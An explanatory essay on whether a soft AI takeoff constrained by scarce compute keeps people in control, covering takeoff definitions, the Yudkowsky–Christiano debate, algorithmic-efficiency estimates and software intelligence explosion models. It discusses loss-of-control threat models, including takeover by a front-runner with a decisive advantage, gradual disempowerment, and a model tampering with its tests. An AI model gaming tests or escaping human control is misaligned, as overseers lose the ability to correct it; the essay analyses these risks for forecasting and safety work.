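# Soft AI takeoff with limited compute and the risk of losing control

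## The question and the terms needed to judge it

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work to AI that far exceeds them. A *soft* takeoff (often called "slow") takes years and has no sudden jump. A *hard* takeoff takes days to months, too fast for people to react.

Many people think of a soft takeoff as the safe kind. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a discussion site that hosted much of this debate, lists the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec among those who preferred a soft takeoff because they thought it would be safer and easier to engineer. According to the entry, a takeoff might be soft because the learning algorithm could need more computing power than the available hardware can provide. Together, these points suggest the comforting argument that a shortage of chips and electricity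 would slow AI progress enough for people to stay in charge.

That may be right, but it is hard to judge as it stands, partly because the people who argue about it use the same words for different things. On LessWrong, a "soft" takeoff is one that takes anything from years to decades. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is therefore soft by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

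### Speed and jumps

Treating "slow" and "smooth" as one property causes worse confusion. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes speed, which is how fast capability rises, from continuity, which is whether it rises predictably or in unexpected leaps.

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year. If it speeds up to 10 points a month, along a curve that forecasters had predicted, the takeoff is fast but has no jump. If it instead keeps rising by 10 points a year for a decade, except for one week when someone finds a better training method and the index gains 40 points, the takeoff is slow but includes a jump worth four years of ordinary progress. People would then have ten years to prepare in general, but no warning of the most important week.

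A soft takeoff, as defined above, must be both slow and free of jumps, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A chip shortage mainly affects pace. It is much weaker evidence against jumps, since a researcher can discover a better algorithm without buying more chips. Smooth early progress also doesn't guarantee smooth progress later. A comment on Issa Rice's wiki, under *Soft-hard takeoff*, treats continuity as a claim about the period before a fast phase would begin, so a fast phase could still follow.

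### How the dispute arose

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added a condition, which Gizmodo discusses and people who quote him often leave out: the machine has to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning doesn't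 depend on it.

It depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next, which Good's argument leaves open. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) borrows a symbol for this quantity, *k*, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In the first self-sustaining pile, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, *k* was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

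Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered this as an illustration and not as proof by analogy. He used it to separate three outcomes for AI that works on AI:

- *Fizzle* (*k* below one): each gain costs so much more effort than the last that self-improvement peters out.
- *Combustion* (*k* slightly above one): AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, on a timescale that gives people some chance to react.
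- *Explosion* (prompt *k* well above one): an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to hardware that already exists, and so improves without waiting for new chip factories.

The delay in building new factories matters to anyone who counts on scarce hardware to slow AI progress. If AI can improve only through new factories, they set the pace, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. If software improvements can sustain progress on their own, the factories limit it much less.

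Yudkowsky leaned towards an explosion inside a single project. In the extreme version he described, the leader's abilities rise so fast near the end that a rival only seven days behind can't catch up. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, and a 2013 book collects their exchanges. Hanson expected many projects to trade and copy improvements, so that none could get far ahead of the rest. He still thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months. In 2014 Bostrom developed the sudden takeoff scenario, including the possibility that the front-runner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world if its holder chose to.

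The best-known case for a gradual takeoff is now the one AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would have nearly as large an effect. The world should therefore already look very strange before the strongest systems arrive. Christiano thought that history mostly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

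The objection Christiano took most seriously concerns chimpanzees. Their brains are not so different from ours, yet they are nowhere near being able to run a space programme. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers will select AI for usefulness, so its usefulness should increase more evenly. Yudkowsky still thought the comparison showed that a small change in design can bring a very large change in generality, whatever the selection was aiming at. The comparison can't settle their disagreement, and Christiano was never certain of his side. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

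### Christiano's test

Christiano also proposed a test that could, in principle, show who was right. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Doubling in *n* years requires annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1, which is about 19% for four years and 100% for one year. At 3% a year, a fairly ordinary rate for the world economy, output takes about 23 years to double. The test is therefore whether the economy spends several years growing at about 19% on its way from 3% to 100%.

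Take two invented economies. One grows by 15, 20, 22, 25, 50 and then 100% in successive years. Its first four years multiply output by 2.1, so it has completed a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff is slow. The other grows by 3, 3, 5, 10, 40 and then 100%. Its best four years before the last multiply output by only 1.67, so the takeoff is fast. (The four-year interval has to finish first. Otherwise almost any explosion would pass, because four years that include a one-year doubling will normally include a doubling.)

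The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish a *capabilities* takeoff, in which AI itself improves, from an *impact* takeoff, in which its effect on the world grows. Christiano's test concerns impact, because it measures AI's effect on the economy. Regulation or slow adoption might keep capable systems out of the economy for years, in which case the test could indicate a fast takeoff even though the technology had developed gradually. Control could also fail before economic output changes at all. Yudkowsky expected roughly this, with growth staying near its usual rate until the world ends abruptly.

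Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses a measure closer to the technology. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts once AI could readily automate it, even if no one has yet adopted AI for that task.

"Slow" is a poor label for a soft takeoff, because if weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist, AI changes the world sooner than it would under a hard takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes this point and recommends contrasting "smooth" with "sharp", or "soft" with "hard". A soft takeoff may still last only a few years, and people who take "slow" to mean "far off" will misjudge how long they have.

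### Compute, capability and control

*Compute* means computing hardware and the calculations it performs. AI developers use it to *train* models, which means using large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. They also use it for *experiments*, smaller trials that show which changes to the training are worth making, and for *inference*, which means running finished models to do work. A shortage can rule out training a larger model, leave a good idea untested, or limit how many copies of a model work at once. Developers can often move chips from one use to another, so hardware that trained a model last month may be running copies of it this month.

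*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Multiplying the two gives *effective compute*, the quantity on which Davidson built his framework:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer doubles its hardware and triples its software efficiency, its effective compute rises sixfold. Without the new hardware, it would still triple. "Limited compute" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean limited hardware or limited effective compute. A cap on chips also caps effective compute only if software stops improving, and software is expected to keep improving.

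Two measures track the resulting AI capabilities. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score per model. A combined index can stay informative for longer than an individual benchmark, which stops being useful once models solve nearly all its problems. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

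A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long skilled people need, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, often 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and having models attempt the same tasks. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes. The estimate depends on which tasks METR includes.

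Neither measure shows whether people can direct a system once they have built it. *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend, as when a model meant to write working software learns to tamper with the tests instead. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or can do so only through extreme effort or sacrifice. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since people can catch a misaligned system and retrain it. Loss of control could come through a sudden takeover or through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step until their influence is gone.

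### The reassuring argument

With these terms in place, the comforting thought becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Scarce hardware keeps AI progress slow.
2. Slow progress stays visible, and many projects share in it.
3. People can correct what they can see and what no single project owns.

If all three are true, a soft takeoff on limited compute should leave people in control.

This claim is stronger than the one its sympathisers usually defend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), an essay that reconstructs the position of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, claims that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one and, separately, that it is possible to get through a slow one safely. Both could be true while the risk remained large, since being safer than a fast takeoff is a low bar.

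The argument also needs all three premises to be true. Someone who gives the first an 80% chance, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 80% if both are, should put the chance that all three are true at only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but they show that an argument can be shaky even when each premise is fairly likely. Any one premise can fail while the other two hold, so each needs its own evidence. If one fails, people might still keep control, but the reason to expect that would have to come from a different argument.

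Scarce hardware might not keep progress slow. If the world's stock of chips stayed fixed while AI systems made training ten times more efficient every four months, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. Even if slow progress would be visible and widely shared, and people would correct its faults, those benefits would not be assured if progress were this fast. How likely this is depends on whether AI research can speed itself up without new hardware, and on what the measured pace shows so far.

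Progress can also be slow but hidden or concentrated. A developer can keep its strongest system in-house for a year while everyone else studies the previous one. Scarce compute may even make concentration worse, because expensive chips go to whoever can pay for them, and a few projects pull ahead. Faults in such a system are harder to correct than they might be if people could see them and no single project owned the system. The question is then whether a modest lead can grow into a decisive one.

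The premise about correction can fail even when everyone can see the fault. People may not know how to repair it, and a repair takes money and time. Sharing makes this harder in one respect. If forty projects are level, one that pauses for repairs falls behind the other thirty-nine, and a fix that all of them need requires all of them to agree. Yudkowsky's sketch of a widely distributed takeoff has no runaway leader, and it ends with plenty of trade among machine intelligences but no global coordination. Humans, who can't copy the new algorithms into their own brains, tend to get left out of the growth unless some of the AIs specifically want to help them.

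## Measuring how tightly hardware limits AI

The reassuring argument assumes that hardware is scarce, but "limited compute" can describe at least three situations with different causes. Developers can get around some much more easily than others.

Under the mildest hardware limits, the stock of chips keeps growing but more slowly than before. Shortages of money, chips and electricity usually have this effect, as do long construction times.

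A fixed stock of chips is a harsher limit, because nobody adds any. A war or an embargo might keep the stock fixed for years. Over a few months, a fixed stock is a fair approximation even in normal times, since chip orders take months to arrive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also holds hardware constant, because new chips are unlikely to matter on the short timescales that worry people most.

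A legal cap usually limits the size of a single training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs). One proposed international agreement would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses this proposal and puts present runs at around 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that limit. Such a cap doesn't stop a developer from buying more chips, running more experiments below the limit, or running more copies of a finished model.

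### Why hardware growth might slow

The best-developed case for slower growth concerns *lead time*, the wait between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to it. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but one that needs a million has to wait for new buildings and power plants.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
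|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These are Epoch AI's figures from 2025. The last row reflects how far such an investment would exceed existing production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced the equivalent of one to two million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in 2024, while $300 billion of compute might require tens or hundreds of millions. Upgrading an existing factory is faster than building a new one, but the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. AI chips also need fast memory, which other companies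 make in their own factories. Expanding the electricity supply is slow too, as the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

The second phase of Colossus, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. Investors will therefore probably fund growth in stages of about tenfold, waiting to see what each stage earns before they fund the next. If each stage also takes longer to build than the last, the delays accumulate.

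Epoch AI projects compute growth for OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Even on that slower path, which people call a shortage, hardware would still grow substantially, by about 1.5 times a year for a decade.

This was a forecast, and lead times vary. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical, while Meta's planned Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. Governments could speed up permits or pay for construction in advance, and better measures of what a model is worth might let investors commit sooner. Epoch AI is confident about the direction of the effect but says it could be about half as large. It also notes that a developer can shift chips from other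 uses into training, which could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in the total stock begins to slow.

### What software can make up for

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, which it released in 2020. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this pair to illustrate how the same compute can produce a more capable system. A hardware limit restricts only the physical part of effective compute.

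Developers can also get around the limit with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Each answer takes more inference compute, but a developer without enough compute for a larger training run may well have enough for longer answers.

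The best-known estimate is that training efficiency rises about 3× a year, meaning that a developer needs a third as much training compute each year to reach the same performance. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The statistical model relates performance to the number of *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training data and the date. If later systems do better than their size and data would predict, the difference counts as better software. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×.

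Ho's later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about 6×. It relates a combined benchmark score, of the kind behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compute by a straight line:

C = *k* · log(*F*) + *b*

Here *C* is capability and *F* is training compute. The main method assumes that better software raises *b*, so the whole line moves up and the saving in compute is the same for small and large models. Other methods in the same work gave 10× and 20×.

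The highest figures, 16× to 60× a year, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis draws best-fit lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their capability at the time. The figures include gains from *post-training*, the training a model gets after its initial training on huge amounts of text.

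"Catch-up" describes how quickly a later developer can match something that someone has already achieved. The later developer has help that the first one lacked, above all *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute that went into the original. But distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce last year's best model without providing a way to build next year's. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, lists this among the weaknesses of effective compute, a concept that puts copies made with less compute and new capabilities on the same scale.

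The trend lines are also based on few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that training becomes 5^12, or 244 million, times more efficient each year. The statistical models avoid such absurd results but usually assume that every laboratory has equally good software on a given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that correcting this assumption in one of the models could make its estimate of progress as much as nine times slower.

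The compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, according to a guess in an Epoch AI article by someone who worked on some of the estimates of this rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower fall on a narrower measure. The compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

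### A fifty-fold shortage

Suppose a developer has one fiftieth of the training compute it would like. If efficiency rises by a factor *g* each year, it will have risen by *g*^*t* after *t* years. Software has made up for an *N*-fold shortage when *g*^*t* = *N*, so

*t* = ln(*N*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *N* = 50, ln(*N*) is 3.91. At 3× a year, ln(*g*) is 1.10, and the wait is 3.91 / 1.10, or about 3.6 years.

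| Estimate | How researchers made it | Gain per year | Time to offset a 50-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 3× | 3.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability score from many benchmarks | 6× | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, low end | Lines through the most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.4 years |
| MIRI, high end | Same | 60× | 1.0 year |

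On these figures, making hardware fifty times scarcer delays a developer by one to four years. That is how long the developer would need to improve its software enough to match what fifty times the hardware could do with today's software. A rival that has fifty times the hardware will normally improve its software too, so the gap between them may not close at all.

### Testing the example

The formula treats *g* as a property of software alone, but researchers measured *g* while developers were using more and more hardware. If some of the gain depended on the extra hardware, that part would shrink or vanish when the hardware stopped growing.

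Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this dependence by training models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped individual components for older ones to measure how much compute each newer one had saved. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements and the change from the older LSTM design, which reads text one piece after another, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

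They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer had changed the slope *k* in the equation above, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models, around 10^22 FLOP, the team estimated a 352× gain from switching to Transformers.

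A second gain that depended on scale came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Developers following OpenAI's earlier advice had made their models too large for the text they trained on. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, and Gundlach and colleagues credit the correction with a 3.7× gain at 2023 scale.

Their estimate of total progress from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360×. The two gains that depend on scale multiply to about 1,300×, which leaves 2.6× for everything else, or about 9% a year over eleven years. At that rate, offsetting a fifty-fold shortage would take about 45 years.

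Forty-five years is probably far too pessimistic, because it assumes that a developer with fixed hardware gets nothing from new algorithms like the Transformer, which was a large improvement even at small scale. Forethought used an earlier version of the same study to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growing compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. A fifty-fold gain is 5.6 doublings, so it would take about 6.1 years at constant compute instead of 3.3. However, nearly all the progress at constant compute came from the Transformer, and a developer can't count on finding a comparable algorithm every few years.

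The choice of baseline makes a surprising difference here. Many recent Transformers are *mixtures of experts*, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Measured against LSTMs, a series of ever larger ones appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year. Measured against ordinary Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues' assumed gain is a constant 2×, so the series shows no yearly progress. Nothing about the models differs between the two measurements. (The constant 2× may itself be wrong. Forethought cites studies that estimate gains of 7× and 20×, growing with scale, which would make past progress depend on hardware even more.)

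This study has important limitations. The models in its scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to large modern systems means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the LSTM's slope would change the totals. The study also covers innovations only through 2023, leaves out post-training, and takes the effect of better data from other studies.

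Better data might explain much of the progress that better algorithms don't. Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and examples generated by other models. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently kept rising for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than algorithms that depend on scale. If better data is behind much of the progress, a hardware limit would slow software less. Some data techniques may even work best in small training runs. Forethought mentions a study that found filtering helped small runs but hurt very large ones.

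Developers need compute to discover improvements as well as to use them. An idea that works well at scale can look unremarkable in a small trial, and many others look good in a small trial but fail at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Developers can still use chips withheld from a large training run for experiments, but if the stock of chips is fixed, every large experiment leaves fewer for other work.

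Forethought also argues that if hardware stopped growing after a rapid build-up, progress on the fixed hardware might be faster than the record at 10^18 FLOP suggests. Each increase in scale may open up new algorithms that researchers take years to explore, so most of the newest ones would still be unexplored when growth stopped. Nobody has tested this, and it is hard to see how anyone could before hardware reaches that larger scale.

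If the stock of hardware keeps growing, but more slowly, 3.6 years is probably somewhat too short. If the stock is fixed, six years seems a more defensible starting point at historical rates, with a very wide margin of error on both sides. A cap on the size of training runs blocks the gains that need large runs, so it should hold for longer than a steady 3× a year would imply, but researchers can still run as many small experiments as they can pay for.

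### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the dependence on hardware into a forecast. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast efficiency improves. *E* is the compute available for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

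In this model, efficiency can keep growing exponentially only if experimental compute does too. Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates. From that, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If horizons are doubling every seven months and the growth rate of compute halves, horizons will then double every fourteen months. If compute stops growing, efficiency still improves under the second equation, but by a smaller percentage each year.

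One analysis used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as the press reported them in 2025. In these, growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the projected date at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that harder milestone later and more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

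One check supports part of the model. If time horizon depends on effective compute as assumed, plotting the two on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family of AI models that use the same algorithms at different sizes, and every family's line should have the same slope. Across two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a common slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its training data. Two families are a small sample, and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

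The forecast is more useful for the size of the delay than for its dates. It starts from the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025, whereas Tadepalli cites a later METR estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. If the faster pace holds, AI will be able to do month-long tasks earlier than forecast, with or without a slowdown. The model also assumes that experimental compute is the only limit on research, so more or better researchers, human or artificial, can't speed it up. Anyone who thinks AI could soon do much of the research will therefore reject the forecast.

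### Counting AI workers

A developer that can't train a larger model can still run many copies of the one it has. The number of workers this provides depends on the chips' total compute and how much each worker uses. The four steps below estimate that number for a million H100s, the low end of TSMC's output in 2024.

1. *Find the usable computing power.* Epoch AI takes an H100 to perform 10^15 FLOP per second and to achieve about 30% of that in training. A million of them deliver 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
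2. *Convert it into text.* Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly 2 FLOP for every parameter in use. For an invented model with 100 billion parameters in use, that is 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chips can process 1.5 billion tokens per second.
3. *Multiply by the 86,400 seconds in a day.* This gives about 130 trillion tokens a day.
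4. *Divide by the tokens in one day's work.* Suppose that doing what a skilled person does in a day takes 10 million tokens, counting everything the model reads, drafts and discards. The chips can then do the work of about 13 million people.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A chip generating text often waits for data from its memory, so it may run at far less than 30% of its top speed. If it runs at 5%, and the developer reserves half its chips for training and experiments, the 13 million falls to about 1.1 million. If a day's work also takes 100 million tokens, the figure falls to about 110,000.

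The number of AI workers can also be estimated from spending. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a worker that uses 10 million tokens a day costs $50 a day. In mid-2025, OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute, or $36 million a day. If it had spent all of that on running models at this price, it could have paid for about 700,000 workers. Market prices usually include a profit for the supplier, so the same hardware might support more.

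The human brain gives a third, very rough comparison. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that averages 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as one H100 at full speed. At 30% of full speed, a million H100s would match 300,000 brains working day and night, or about 1.3 million people working forty hours a week. This comparison assumes that the software is as efficient as a brain, and the figure for the brain is itself a guess.

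Better software raises the count without new chips. It does this by improving *inference* efficiency, or how little compute a model needs to run at a fixed level of performance, which can rise at a different rate from training efficiency. Tadepalli uses an estimate that inference efficiency grows 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. The estimate is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using models that anyone can download. It excludes the part of the fall that came from cheaper hardware.

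At a growth rate of 3.22× a year, a stock of chips that supports a million workers today would support 3.2 million in a year and 10.4 million in two. At the low and high ends of the interval, the two-year figure would be 2.4 million and 46 million. Tadepalli compares this to population growth among automated researchers.

The comparison works as long as the workers are copies of the same model. If the developer switches to a larger and more capable model, each copy may need more compute, and the number of copies could fall. Extra copies also don't help with tasks the model can't do. For tasks it can do, however, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could have a workforce that triples every year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarce hardware keeps AI's influence small.

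### How far efficiency could rise

Physical limits would eventually stop these gains. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate how much each source of effective compute could still grow, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13, with a range of 9 to 17 |
| Chip technology, current designs | about 2 |
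| Chip technology, up to a basic limit on energy use | about 6 in total |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | about 9 more |

The February 2025 estimate of how much software could improve starts from a comparison with the human brain. It assumes that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one in the brain, software would have at least 5 orders of magnitude left to gain. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution had to work within biological constraints.

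Both halves of that calculation are open to question. If a system trained with 10^26 FLOP, Forethought's figure for present runs, matched people, the gap to the brain would be 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the central estimate would drop from 13 to 10. One estimate of the room for improvement beyond the brain applies the balance between model size and data found for Chinchilla to an ideal learner, which would then have a brain the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a Forethought researcher, explains why he doubts this estimate in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast discussion with Davidson.

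The chip figures have a firmer basis in physics. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per FLOP, which allows 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Present chips achieve about 10^13, so efficiency could improve more than a millionfold. For production on Earth, they suppose that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold from 0.1–0.3%, and that solar power could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold.

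Physical limits are too distant to hold AI back during a takeoff that lasts a few years. If software improved 3× a year, it would need 21 years to gain 10 orders of magnitude and 27 years to gain 13. Unless AI greatly speeds up its own development, the difficulty of finding improvements and getting enough compute to test them will slow software well before physical limits do.

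## Working out whether AI research can speed itself up on fixed hardware

Human researchers did nearly all the work behind the software progress of the past decade. If AI systems took over that work, better software would give developers more and better automated researchers, which could then improve the software again. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether this loop could make software progress accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. They call such acceleration a *software intelligence explosion*.

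This kind of explosion doesn't require a sudden jump, so a takeoff that people expected to be soft because chips were scarce could still become fast. Eth and Davidson add that rules tied to chip counts or training compute would soon be out of date, because the leading systems would improve without using more of either.

### How software growth depends on research

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. The time-horizon forecast in the previous section used a version of it in which experimental compute was the only input. A more general version is

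d*A*/d*t* = *a* · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*A* is again algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and *a* is a constant. For now, research effort means the number of researchers.

λ sets how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the pace. It is probably lower, because people working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers raises the pace by only about 52%. β has the same meaning as in that forecast: the higher it is, the faster new ideas become harder to find.

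Dividing both sides by *A* gives growth in proportional terms:

growth rate of *A* = *a* · *R*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, *R* stays the same while *A*^β rises, so growth slows. AI developers have avoided this slowdown by hiring many more researchers every year.

Full automation would remove the need to hire. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement adds more research power than the next improvement requires, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. The ratio of the two is the *returns to software research*:

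*r* = λ / β

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, continues at a constant growth rate when *r* is exactly 1, and slows when *r* is below 1. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, *r* is 1 if doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples efficiency.

The model also says how long each step takes. Every doubling of *A* lasts 2^(β(1−*r*)) times as long as the one before it.

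### Five doublings

Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of software takes 4 months. Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic easy.

| Months needed for | *r* = 1.3 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 3rd doubling | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 4th doubling | 2.1 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 5th doubling | 1.7 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
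| **All five (32-fold)** | **14** | **20** | **32** |
| Ten (about 1,000-fold) | 19 | 40 | 121 |

At *r* = 0.7, progress slows from the start, yet software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under three years. At the historical estimate of 3× a year, the same gain would take about 38 months. Outcomes on either side of the threshold differ dramatically only later. The next five doublings take less than 5 months at *r* = 1.3 and more than seven years at *r* = 0.7.

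Showing that *r* is below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process, but not a large gain. If 32-fold better software were enough to put AI beyond the control of the people overseeing it, it would be little reassurance that a thousandfold gain would take ten years.

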